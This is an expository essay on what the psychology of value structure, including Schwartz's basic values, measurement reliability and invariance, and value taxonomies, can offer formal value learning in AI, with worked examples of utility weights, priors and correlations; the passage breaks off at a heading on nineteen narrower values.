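# What the Psychology of Value Structure Can Offer Formal Value Learning

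## What a value learner needs to know, and what psychologists measure

In value learning, an AI system tries to infer what a person values from their behaviour, judgements or statements, in a form it can use. This is one part of value alignment, the wider effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They found that substantial publishing on the subject began around 2015, and that papers often defined the term shallowly or not at all. According to Steinert's *Psychology and Value* (2023), Philip Vernon and Gordon Allport put forward the first psychological theory of values in 1931. Psychologists have been writing questionnaires about values ever since.

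Patterns in people's values would be very useful to a value learner. If people who care about tradition nearly always care about security too, a system that has seen someone choose tradition a few times could make a decent guess about how much they value security before seeing any choice that involves it. Psychologists do report such patterns, but a questionnaire score is a different quantity from the number a value learner needs, and converting one to the other requires assumptions that can fail.

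### From choices to weights

Take a person with two job offers. A value learner would describe each job by a list of features, here monthly pay and free hours per week, and would give it a utility, which is a weighted sum:

U(job) = w(pay) × pay + w(time) × free hours

Each w is a value weight, the number the learner gives to how much one consideration counts in the person's choices. Real people do not pick the higher-scoring option every time, so the standard model leaves room for error. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from random utility, an idea with roots in research on perception and on urban transport. At each choice the person compares the two utilities with a random disturbance added to each, and takes whichever total is larger. If the disturbances are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell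 curve), the chance of choosing A over B is logistic:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [U(A) − U(B)]))

The number β sets how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either option, and at a high β they nearly always choose the better one. Researchers call this Boltzmann-rational choice, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that they usually hold β fixed. With more than two options, as in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025), the probability of choosing an option is its exp(U) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all the options.

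Suppose the true weights are 0.3 per €100 of monthly pay and 0.2 per free hour, with β = 1. Job A pays €500 more a month, and job B leaves five more hours free. A's utility is higher by 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, so the person takes A about 62% of the time.

The learner has to infer the weights from the person's choices, so it calculates how probable the observed choices would have been under each candidate set of weights. With the two weights swapped, the chance of choosing A falls to 38%. One choice of A therefore favours the original weights over the swapped ones by only 1.6 to 1, while seven choices of A in ten such decisions favour them by about 7 to 1. A Bayesian learner multiplies the probability of the choices under each set of weights by a prior, the probability it assigned to that set before seeing any data on the person.

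Even unlimited data would not determine the size of the weights. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) explains that the choice probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves those probabilities unchanged. The data can still determine the ratio of the weights, here 0.2 to 0.3, which means the person would give up about €67 a month for one more free hour a week. Economists call this a rate of substitution, and it is what a system needs to choose on someone's behalf.

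### Why choices underdetermine values

All of this assumes that people choose what they want, apart from some noise. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives a simple example of how this assumption can fail. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the can. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but a system that stocks Ben's kitchen would act very differently depending on which it inferred.

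Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing more of a person's behaviour does not, in general, settle what that person prefers. They split a person into a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Ben might like anchovies and plan well, hate anchovies and reliably pick what he hates most, or not care and take anchovies out of fixed habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so watching Ben take more cans will not distinguish between them.

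Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Flipping the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so Ben the lover and Ben the perverse hater are about equally simple, and the explanation with no preferences at all is among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the decomposition most people would find reasonable is complicated, since it has to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people plausibly want and how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply.

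The perverse Ben is implausible, but ruling him out requires assumptions from outside the data. The logistic formula is also an assumption of this kind. Questionnaires require one too, because ticking "very important" is itself behaviour, and we have to assume that it is a sincere and accurate report. Psychology can make some assumptions more plausible than others, but it cannot remove the need for them.

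The problem also arises in ordinary comparison data. When people split 50–50 between two options, the standard model infers that the options are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that one option may instead be much better, with a difference that is hard to notice. A learner cannot distinguish these two cases from comparisons alone.

A value learner also needs to know values that a person has never had occasion to show. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, despite never having seen the cousin near one. Population statistics can fill some of these gaps, much as Spotify predicts whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band. They are less reliable when the circumstances are highly personal, and they can't help when the outcome has no precedent. De Font-Reaulx instead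 reasons from why people value things. The cousin would want to avoid the scorpion because it threatens the cousin's health, which the cousin values. A plain utility function can't support this reasoning. It can score being vaccinated and being free of flu, but it can't represent that someone wants to be vaccinated in order to avoid flu.

### Ratings, factors and error

Steinert writes that most psychologists take values to be broad goals that people consider important across situations. People differ in how important they consider each value relative to the others. In 1973, Milton Rokeach held that everyone has the same 36 values and that each person can rank them all by importance, with no ties. Shalom Schwartz, who arranges a shorter list of basic values in a circle, allows ties.

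The usual raw material is a rating, say from 1 to 7, of how important something is. Researchers compute correlations between ratings across people: a positive correlation means that those who rate one item above the average tend to rate the other above it too. If several items correlate, a researcher may infer a factor, an unobserved dimension that lies behind them. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, illustrate this with attitudes to immigration. Three items ask whether immigrants should be welcome, get support on arrival, and get encouragement to come. The model for each answer is

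answer = intercept + loading × factor + error

where the loading is how strongly the answer moves with the underlying attitude, and the intercept is the answer to expect when the factor stands at zero.

The error term matters a good deal. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores on a measure that is not random error. Convergent validity is the agreement between different measures meant to capture the same thing. Both can be low, as they are for some measures of appetite for risk. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of risk appetite from 579,114 respondents. Reliability averaged 0.61 when people described their own willingness to take risks, but only 0.25 when they chose between gambles or did similar tasks. Agreement across measures was low.

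Some of that disagreement must come from measurement error. Two measures with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 can correlate at no more than √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39, even if they measure exactly the same trait and their errors are unrelated. That is below the 0.5 that *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* uses as a rule of thumb for acceptable convergent validity. The choice tasks, which most resemble a value learner's own data, also did worse than asking people directly, which is somewhat awkward for value learning.

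The data that developers use to train AI have the same weakness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs and developers train the model on their judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. It also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, whereas random noise would mostly have cancelled out.

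Comparing groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each group. Measurement invariance has three levels, which Leitgöb and colleagues explain by comparing Germany with the United States.

- Configural invariance holds if the same three items reflect one attitude to immigration in both countries. On its own this licenses no numerical comparison.
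- Metric invariance holds if the loadings are equal as well, so that a given shift in attitude moves each answer equally far in both countries. Researchers may then compare how the attitude varies with age.
- Scalar invariance holds if the intercepts are equal too, so that a German and an American with the same attitude give the same answers on average. Only then may researchers compare the two countries' averages. If politeness lifted American answers on the "welcome" item by half a point at every level of the attitude, Americans would look warmer towards immigrants than they are.

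A value learner's prior contains averages as well as correlations, so building that prior from ratings pooled across countries requires scalar invariance or a way to correct for its absence.

### Three things called a tradeoff

When psychologists report that two values trade off, they may mean a negative correlation across people, where those who rate one highly tend to rate the other low. Or they may mean a ranking within one person, who puts career before family when the two conflict. A value learner needs a rate of substitution, which is how much of one good a person will give up for a given amount of another.

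People's ratings of their values, and the correlations between those ratings, don't determine how much of one value they would give up for another. Suppose Ada rates career success 6 out of 7 and time with family 4, while Tom rates them 4 and 6. In a population of Adas and Toms, the correlation between the two ratings would be −1, the strongest tradeoff the statistic allows. Ada works late four nights a week and would give up ten percentage points of her chance of promotion for one more evening a week at home. Tom is already home most evenings and would give up five. Ada would therefore sacrifice more of her career prospects for the same evening, even though she ranks career higher. This is consistent because the ratings measure importance in general and have no units, while the rate of substitution measures what someone would give up for one more evening, given how many they already have.

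Correlations across people can also mislead because the relationship may reverse within a single person. In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) borrow an example from typing. Fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because they have more practice, but any given typist makes more errors when typing faster. In six datasets, mostly of moods and symptoms that people reported repeatedly, Fisher and colleagues found two to four times as much variation within individuals as across groups. None of the datasets concerned values, but the mechanism in *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* easily applies to them. When two activities draw on the same resource, people with plenty of it may do more of both, although each person has to take from one to add to the other. For example, retired people may volunteer and garden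 more than people in work, but they still have less time to volunteer when they spend more time gardening.

"Cluster" is ambiguous too. It can mean a set of values whose ratings rise and fall together across people, or a group of people with similar profiles, distinct from other groups. Height and weight rise and fall together, but people do not divide into a tall, heavy type and a short, light type with nobody in between. Distinct groups can also exist without correlated values. If a population consisted of four equal groups, one for each combination of high and low on two values, the groups would be obvious but the correlation between the values would be zero. A learner can use a cluster of values to estimate one of a person's weights from another. If there are clusters of people, it can work out which group someone belongs to and estimate their weights from those of the other members.

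### Where structure could enter a learner

Psychological findings could inform four parts of a value learner: the list of features, the prior over weights, the rule for combining weights, and the assumption about change over time.

The list of features comes first, because a learner cannot give weight to a consideration that is not on it. If better-paid jobs also have longer commutes and someone turns one down, a learner with no feature for commuting will infer that money matters little to that person. Lists of values from psychology could help check for such gaps, but a longer list is not enough by itself. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which concerns robots that learn from people's comparisons of the robots' movements, the model drops any feature the person was not attending to, because the answer carries no information about it.

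Correlations between values belong most naturally in the prior. Suppose two weights are jointly normal across people, each with a mean and standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.5. If the learner finds that someone's first weight is 2, it should lower its guess for the second from 1 to 0.5. The gain in certainty is modest, because a correlation of −0.5 removes a quarter of the variance and one of −0.2 removes only 4%. The correlations must also be between weights, and the example of Ada and Tom shows why correlations between ratings shouldn't be substituted without checking.

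The weighted sum assumes a fixed rate of substitution, however many free evenings a person already has. Psychological evidence could favour some other rule for combining weights. A more basic assumption is that each option has a single score. If it does, then under the logistic model the log odds of the choices (the logarithm of the chance of one option over the chance of the other) must sum to zero around any cycle of options. Xing tested this on people's votes between language models in Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing them, and found a cyclic component larger than sampling noise could explain. People's values need not be cyclic, because Xing shows that uneven attention can produce the same pattern. Xing also constructs a case in which the fitted scores rank a worse option above a better one, although the majority picks the better option in every pair.

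A learner that pools a person's choices from ten years assumes that the weights did not change. Psychologists usually report rank-order stability, which is how far people keep their position relative to others, and this does not measure whether each person's weights changed. If a war made everyone care more about security by the same amount, rank-order stability would be perfect, but every weight learned before the war would be out of date. AI systems may also shape the values they serve, which is partly why McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process. For example, a system that keeps offering Ada overtime could learn a preference that it helped to create.

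## Proposals to build psychological structure into value learning

Several researchers have argued that psychology should supply the assumptions about people in a value learner's prior, or at least a structure for those assumptions. They draw on quite different parts of psychology, and they mostly argue for their proposals without testing them on a learner.

### Emotions shared with other mammals

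Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, start from neuroscience. They consider inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches a person act and infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour. They imagine a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious but has no representation of the family's affection for it, and so cooks it for dinner. They argue that a learner with a better initial guess about human values would need fewer examples to get them right, and so would do less damage while learning.

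Sarma and Hay base that initial guess on the work of Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who sort mammalian emotion into seven systems: seeking (which drives exploration), rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief (the distress of a young animal separated from its caregiver), and play. Sarma and Hay then divide human values into these mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. If most of the variety in what people want comes from cognition and culture, the starting point could be fairly simple. Apparent conflicts might also be shallow. In their example, one friend wants Indian food for the spice and the other wants Italian for the noodles, so a Thai restaurant suits them both.

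The seven systems would be most useful for drawing up the list of features. Designers who worked from them would remember to include attachment to the dog, which falls under care. But a prior also needs numerical estimates of how much weight people typically give to care, how widely they differ, and whether those who give it a lot of weight also give a lot to play. Sarma and Hay don't provide these estimates or calculate how many examples their starting point would save. They suggest checking the idea by running inverse reinforcement learning on large collections of video and comparing the goals it infers for humans with those it infers for other mammals.

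They also came to worry about the underlying science. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, pointed to low replication rates in several fields and called for a targeted effort to replicate the "linchpin" results that an account of human values would rest on. They mention, for example, the dispute between Panksepp, who held that emotions come from evolved programs shared by mammals, and Lisa Feldman Barrett, who holds that people mostly construct emotions through social inference. Barrett has also questioned how reliable and general the older studies are. If she is right, the seven systems are a poor starting point for the proposal. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, called reproducibility "a key obstacle" and began collecting studies worth replicating. They also offered another division of human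 values alongside the original, with a separate layer for specifically human rewards such as storytelling and gift-giving. Both divisions seem about equally reasonable, which suggests that the evidence doesn't constrain either very tightly.

### Values that follow from other values

De Font-Reaulx, who used the scorpion in the bedroom to show how people predict each other's values, wants learners to make the same kind of inference. The proposal comes with a formula:

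V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to a person, and r(o) is the part that the person values for its own sake. The sum covers the other outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on that o makes more or less likely. To get the impact of o on x, take the expected value of x happening or not happening if o occurs, and subtract the same quantity if o does not occur. This simplifies to

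Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

which is how much the person cares about x, multiplied by how much difference they believe o makes to its probability.

De Font-Reaulx applies this to Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose she assigns flu a value of −10 and staying well a value of 0, and believes vaccination cuts her risk of flu from 30% to 10%. The impact of vaccination is then −10 × (0.1 − 0.3) = 2. If she slightly dislikes injections, so that r = −0.5, the total value is 1.5 and she gets vaccinated. If she believed she was already immune, the impact would be 0, the total would be −0.5, and she would not get vaccinated.

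A system that watched Miriam get vaccinated might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. It would then expect her to want the injection even when she thought she was immune. It would also have no grounds for inferring that she wants to avoid flu, so it couldn't predict that she would rather not share an office with someone who has it. With the formula, a learner can infer from the vaccination that she wants to avoid flu, and from that predict her preference about the office.

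De Font-Reaulx specifies that the probabilities in the formula should describe what would happen if someone brought o about, because ordinary correlations can mislead. For example, if frail people get vaccinated more often, vaccination could appear to cause flu. The sum should also include only the direct effects of o. Flu is bad partly because it means missing work, so V(flu) already includes the missed work, and a separate term would count it twice.

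A bigger difficulty is that the learner now has to infer beliefs as well as values. Miriam's choice has an impact of 2 whether flu is worth −5 to her and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk by 40 percentage points, or flu is worth −20 and she thinks it cuts her risk by 10. Her choice depends only on the product of the value and the risk reduction, so the learner can't distinguish these cases by watching her get vaccinated. It could distinguish them by asking her how much she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk.

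The distinction between values held for their own sake and values derived from them also matters for the correlations that psychologists report. People who care about health will tend to value whatever they think protects it, so those derived values will correlate across people. If a study then showed that one remedy was useless, its correlation with the others would disappear, even though people still cared about health as much as before. A prior built from correlations is therefore safer if it uses correlations between values that people hold for their own sake.

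Besides having false beliefs, people run out of time and attention. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that learners should assume "resource rationality", meaning that people make sensible use of limited mental resources. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. This assumption would help with the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because a Ben who reliably picks the food he hates most would not be using his mental resources sensibly. A learner would also give more weight to decisions made after long thought than to hasty ones. The assumption is still not inferred from the behaviour itself, but psychologists can at least test whether particular mistakes fit it.

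### Kinds of value

Two vegans could order the same meals for years, one for health and the other for ethical reasons. In *The heterogeneity of human value types* (2022), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that a single utility function hides such differences, and that it treats a taste for one flavour of jelly bean and a Muslim's refusal to eat pork as the same sort of thing. He argues more generally that people categorise things because categories help them learn and generalise, and that knowing what kind of value is involved should help an AI system in the same way.

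Miller lists six ways in which kinds of value differ. The right-hand column of the table shows where a value learner could incorporate each one.

| Difference | Miller's illustration | What it could change in a learner |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to tradeoffs | Wedding vows and film choices | The rule for combining weights |
| Links to other values | Religion predicts diet better than taste in films | The correlations in the prior |
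| Public display | Politics invites more posturing than choice of airline seat | How far to trust stated values |
| Heritability | Siblings' values are more alike than cousins' | Guesses based on relatives |
| Cultural transmission | Cuisines, fashions and rituals spread differently | Guesses based on family and community |
| Change with age | Some food aversions may be fixed by age 10 | How quickly to discount old choices |

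Openness to tradeoffs is the hardest to represent with the weighted sum. If someone refuses to eat pork for €10, and again for €1,000, the learner will raise its estimate of the weight on avoiding pork, but any finite weight implies that some larger sum would be enough. If the person would refuse at any price, the learner needs a rule that excludes pork before it adds anything up. An engineer can write such a rule, and can add features that distinguish the two vegans, so Miller's complaint counts more against simple utility functions than against utility theory in general. Miller's examples are also illustrations rather than measurements, and some people who call a value absolute may still give it up if the stakes are high enough.

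However those cases turn out, developers should still follow Miller's advice and test a system on each kind of value separately. A system that has learned someone's tastes in food and films may still be badly wrong about their religion or politics.

### A graph of values

*Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) gives the most detailed specification. It represents a value as a taxonomy (N, E, I), where N is a set of nodes, E is a set of arrows between them, and I assigns each node an importance, which in the paper's examples runs from −1 (opposed) to 1 (of the utmost importance). Some nodes are labels for abstract ideas, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity", and others are properties that a computer can check. Each arrow runs from a more general idea to a more specific one, and properties appear only at the bottom. A node can have several parents, so "equal treatment"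 can fall under both "equality" and "social justice", but the arrows never form a loop.

The running example is uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for help with everyday tasks. A community of single parents understood fairness as balanced give and take, so that nobody could keep asking for help without offering any. That made no sense in a community where volunteers supported older people, because the older people mostly asked for help and rarely offered it. There, fairness meant sharing the work evenly among the volunteers. Both meanings can sit under "fairness" in one taxonomy, with each community giving zero importance to the meaning it rejects.

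The checkable properties address a difficulty with psychologists' lists of values. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, regard Schwartz's theory as a good starting point for AI systems but find its values too abstract to connect directly to behaviour. In their example, a factory pollutes a region but also provides jobs, and its defenders and critics can both appeal to the good of the community.

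Osman and d'Inverno score how well a behaviour fits a taxonomy by multiplying the importance of each property by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, then averaging the products. If give and take has importance 1 and is half satisfied, and even sharing has importance 0.5 and is 90% satisfied, the score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475. A third property with importance zero would lower the score to 0.32 if it stayed in the graph, because it would add nothing to the sum but still count towards the average.

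The approach also depends on defining the properties correctly. Osman and d'Inverno describe give and take as not asking for more help than one offers, but their formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, and satisfaction rises with that ratio, so the greediest users score highest. This is presumably a slip and easy to fix, but a system would apply the formula as written, even though it is labeled "fairness".

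The importance of a parent node must equal an average of the importance of its children. In the shorter *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024), Osman and d'Inverno add that people are not always coherent in this way, but that AI systems can be and could help people become so. The rule lets a program fill in missing numbers. If a parent has importance 0.6 and one of its two children has 0.8, the other child must have 0.4. If the parent's importance is fixed, raising one child's importance always lowers the other's. The averaging alone creates this apparent tradeoff between values.

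The taxonomy cannot record that two values conflict or tend to go together across people, because its arrows only link general ideas to specific ones. Osman and d'Inverno also avoid committing to Schwartz's list or any other, since they found that stakeholders' values varied with the setting. Firefighters in Costa Rica, for example, had different values from firefighters in Catalonia. The importance numbers have to come from the people concerned or from a separate learning method. The model can therefore store what a value learner has found out, but a prior would have to come from somewhere else.

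### What a correlation is worth

None of these proposals includes a calculation of how much a learner would gain from knowing how values relate. A simple example with two of Schwartz's basic values gives a rough idea. His theory treats Power (status and control over others) and Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) as opposed. In this example, the weights people place on the two values are each standardized to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they correlate at −0.5 across people. The −0.5 is only for illustration, and the real correlation would have to come from survey data.

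A learner finds out that Ines's weight on Power is exactly 1, so its best guess for her weight on Universalism becomes −0.5, with a variance of 0.75. It then starts to observe her weight on Universalism directly, with random noise of variance 1 in each observation. Each observation adds 1 to the reciprocal of the variance, so after n observations the remaining variance is

1 / (1/0.75 + n) with the information about Power, and 1 / (1 + n) without it.

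After one observation these are 0.43 and 0.50. After ten they are 0.088 and 0.091, which is hardly a difference at all.

Knowing Ines's weight on Power perfectly is worth only a third of one direct observation of her weight on Universalism, and a single noisy observation of Power is worth only a seventh. The benefit grows when direct observations are noisier. With a noise variance of 10, perfect knowledge of Power would be worth more than three of them. It also grows when the learner knows several related values. At the original noise level, values that together account for half of the variance in Universalism are worth one direct observation, and values that account for 80% are worth four. Sarma and Hay's claim that a better prior saves examples is correct, but with a single moderate correlation the saving is small. The saving matters most for a system that has to act before it has learned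 much about someone.

A wrong correlation does harm in the same circumstances. The table shows the squared error in the estimate of Universalism, averaged across people, when the learner knows each person's weight on Power exactly.

| Direct observations | Learner ignores Power | Assumes −0.5, truth is −0.5 | Assumes −0.5, truth is 0 | Assumes −0.5, truth is +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
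| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.102 |

If the two weights are unrelated, then before any direct observations, assuming a correlation of −0.5 increases the learner's error by as much as it would have reduced it had the assumption been right. If the true correlation is +0.5, the increase is three times as large. At this stage the assumption helps only if the true correlation is at least half as strong as the assumed one, here −0.25 or more negative. The learner will also be overconfident. It reports a variance of 0.75 even when its actual average error is 1.25 (unrelated weights) or 1.75 (wrong sign), so a system that asks for guidance only when it is uncertain will ask too rarely.

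Even a correct correlation makes the estimates worse for people who don't fit the pattern, although it reduces the average error across the population. With a correlation of −0.5, a third of those who give Power more weight than average also give Universalism more weight than average. Suppose Ines is one of them, with a true weight of 1 on both. After one observation of Universalism, the learner's estimate of her Universalism weight will average 0.14, compared with 0.50 if it had ignored Power. After ten observations, the averages are 0.82 and 0.91.

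### Describing values and deciding which to follow

Rage is one of the seven mammalian systems. A learner that represents it might correctly predict that someone wants a neighbour to suffer, but it doesn't follow that an AI system should help bring that about. This is an example of the is-ought problem associated with David Hume: facts about what people value do not, by themselves, determine what anyone ought to do. Tan and colleagues make a related point about expected utility theory, which specifies how an agent can satisfy its preferences but not, for instance, how to value animal lives or when to give up equality for efficiency.

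Sarma and Hay are open to this objection because they describe desirable AI behaviour as "mammalian values merged with AI cognition". They also expect that their work may be combined with work on moral philosophy, and answering the objection would depend heavily on that combination. The objection is weaker against using psychology only to predict what people want. To help Ines, a system still needs to know what she wants, whoever sets the limits on what it may do for her. Tan and colleagues propose that the people affected by a system negotiate standards for its role, such as that of a good assistant, and an assistant that misjudged what people wanted would fill that role badly.

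A better description of a person's values can sometimes make the ethical question clearer. De Font-Reaulx imagines a smoker who would stop if they knew how much harm smoking does. A system could use the formula for V(o) to calculate the value of smoking under the person's actual beliefs and under accurate ones, and the two results would have opposite signs. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which value the system should act on, and the formula doesn't determine this.

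Prediction and recommendation are harder to separate once a system acts on its prior. If Ines has never said anything about Universalism, a system that relies on population data will assume she values it as much as is typical for people who give Power the same weight she does. That may be a reasonable forecast, but other people's values then determine what the system does for her until she objects.

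### Whether weights are the right representation

Other critics object to value weights themselves. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% did not define or describe values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on maximising utility, explicitly or implicitly. Pairs of annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether a paper maximised utility but only 75% of the time on whether it defined value, so the 79% is a rough estimate.

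Drawing on psychology would not satisfy Smart and colleagues either, because they call Schwartz's theory "ultimately monistic" for resolving conflicts between values through a hierarchy of importance. This seems hasty, since they define monism as the view that a single value explains the value of everything, and a person can rank several values without believing that they all reduce to one. The charge applies better to the learner's weighted sum, which turns everything into one number.

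Tan and colleagues develop the point about the single number with a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone might find neither option better, and yet not find them equally good. If they were equally good, an extra €100 a month in one of them should decide the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. The logistic model can't represent this, because in it a 50–50 split means the options are nearly equal. More data would make the learner more certain of a rate of substitution that the person doesn't have.

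They propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, combines the results where they can, and then decides, possibly with some comparisons unresolved. They also doubt that the standards are simple features. Judging whether an action was helpful, for example, means working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. Their proposal still allows for value weights, because they accept that people usually combine their values within a particular context and that a utility function can represent the result there. Weights learned from someone's choices between jobs may therefore not apply when the same person is deciding whether to emigrate. A learner could store a range for each weight and leave the choice to the person whenever different weights within those ranges favour different options. Tzeng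 and Dignum report that researchers have reached no consensus on how to model values that conflict or can't be compared.

### Learning the structure from data

Miller raises an objection to his own position. Psychologists may not need to supply any of this, because a powerful enough algorithm, trained on every book, film, purchase, vote and search query, could probably learn the whole structure of human values by itself. It would also have seen far more behaviour than any psychologist.

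Estimating simple correlations would take less data than that. If a system knew two value weights accurately for 1,000 people and the correlation between them was −0.5, it could estimate that correlation with a standard error of about 0.02. Using its own users' choices would also avoid having to convert ratings into weights. The estimate would be much less precise with only a few noisy choices from each person, but a company with millions of users could compensate by using data from more people.

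Miller replies that people would still need to check whether the system had modelled their values accurately, and whether it used the model when making decisions. Independent psychological findings would give them a standard to compare the model with, but a less useful one if the system had learned its structure from the same questionnaires that produced the findings. Some current practice carries a similar risk of circularity. Smart and colleagues found alignment studies that used simulated people in place of human raters, and any structure that a learner finds in simulated answers may come from the simulator.

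Tan and colleagues suggest using language models to supply the meanings of standards such as "helpful" and "honest", since these models appear to learn how people use such words, and using a more structured model of human decisions to determine how people combine the standards. They proposed this partly because the language models of 2024 reasoned poorly with complex concepts, which is much less true of current models, and partly because a language model is not by itself a good model of how a person decides. Researchers can test how far language models have picked up the human pattern of values, and the answer affects how much a learner would gain from having the structure built in.

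## Rating surveys of basic values

The correlation of −0.5 between Ines's weights on Power and Universalism was only an illustration. Someone designing a value learner who needed a real figure would probably start with Schwartz's theory of basic values, since psychologists have collected ratings for it from hundreds of thousands of people. The ratings support a rough version of Schwartz's circle in many countries, though not all. They provide much weaker evidence about how strongly opposite values trade off, because the same ratings can give a correlation of 0 or about −0.5 between two opposite values, depending on what the researcher does with each person's average rating.

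### Ten values in a circle

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz starts from three demands that all people must meet: their own biological needs, coordination with other people, and the survival of their groups. Conformity, for example, follows from the second and third, since people can't live together for long unless they restrain impulses that would hurt one another. Schwartz derives ten values from these demands. The table lists them in order round the circle, so Security in the last row is next to Power in the first. The last column has shortened portraits from the European Social Survey, which interviews people across Europe every two years. *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* (Strack and Dobewall, 2012) prints the full wording.

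| Value | What the person wants | Portrait of someone who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Wants to be rich and own expensive things |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Hopes people will recognise his achievements |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Likes to spoil himself |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Looks for adventures and takes risks |
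| Self-Direction | Independent thought and action | Makes his own decisions |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Thinks everyone should have equal opportunities |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to him | Wants to help the people around him |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | Follows the customs of his family or religion |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Follows rules even when nobody is watching |
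| Security | Safety and stability | Avoids anything that might endanger him |

Schwartz sorts these values into four groups. Self-enhancement (Power and Achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (Universalism and Benevolence), and openness to change (Self-Direction and Stimulation) lies opposite conservation (Security, Conformity and Tradition). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. The theory treats the circle of values as continuous, like a colour wheel, so the boundaries between neighbouring values are drawn partly for convenience.

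The values form a circle because pursuing one can help or hinder the pursuit of others. Chasing success often gets in the way of helping others, so Achievement conflicts with Benevolence. Seeking novelty tends to undermine old customs, so Stimulation conflicts with Tradition. Achievement and Power are adjacent because success tends to bring status, and status helps with further success.

This argument is about one person acting on two values, but most of the evidence is correlations across people. A pattern within one person can differ from the pattern across people, as it does for the typists who make more errors when they speed up. Schwartz's link between the two patterns is that people tend to care more about values they can easily attain and less about values they can't, so someone whose career leaves no time for friends may gradually care less about Benevolence. Power and Security are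 exceptions, because hardship makes people care about them more.

### The questionnaires

The Schwartz Value Survey, the older of the two main questionnaires, lists 56 or 57 items, each with a short explanation. For example, "EQUALITY (equal opportunity for all)" measures Universalism, and "PLEASURE (gratification of desires)" measures Hedonism. Respondents rate each item as a guiding principle in their own life, from −1 (opposed to their values) through 0 (unimportant) to 7 (of supreme importance).

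The Portrait Values Questionnaire is for children from the age of 11 and for adults without Western schooling, who may find the abstract list difficult. It describes 40 people without mentioning values, for example with "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him", and respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. The score for a value is the average rating of its portraits. The European Social Survey uses 21 portraits, which leaves only two for most values.

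Neither questionnaire makes anyone give anything up. A respondent can call all ten values very important without contradiction.

A learner could still use the list to check its features for gaps, if the list is reasonably complete. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) calls the ten "probably comprehensive" of the orientations that people recognise across cultures. The main evidence is that researchers in 18 countries added items they thought were missing, and the additions correlated with the existing values as expected. But the researchers had assigned each addition to one of the ten beforehand, so the test was not well suited to finding an eleventh. *Do the PVQ and the IRVS Scales for Personal Values*, by Borg, Hermann and colleagues, compares the portraits with a questionnaire that a sociologist built on a different theory. It suggests "peace of mind"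 as a further basic value, and finds that religion fits into the circle but also has a component of its own.

### Nineteen narrower values

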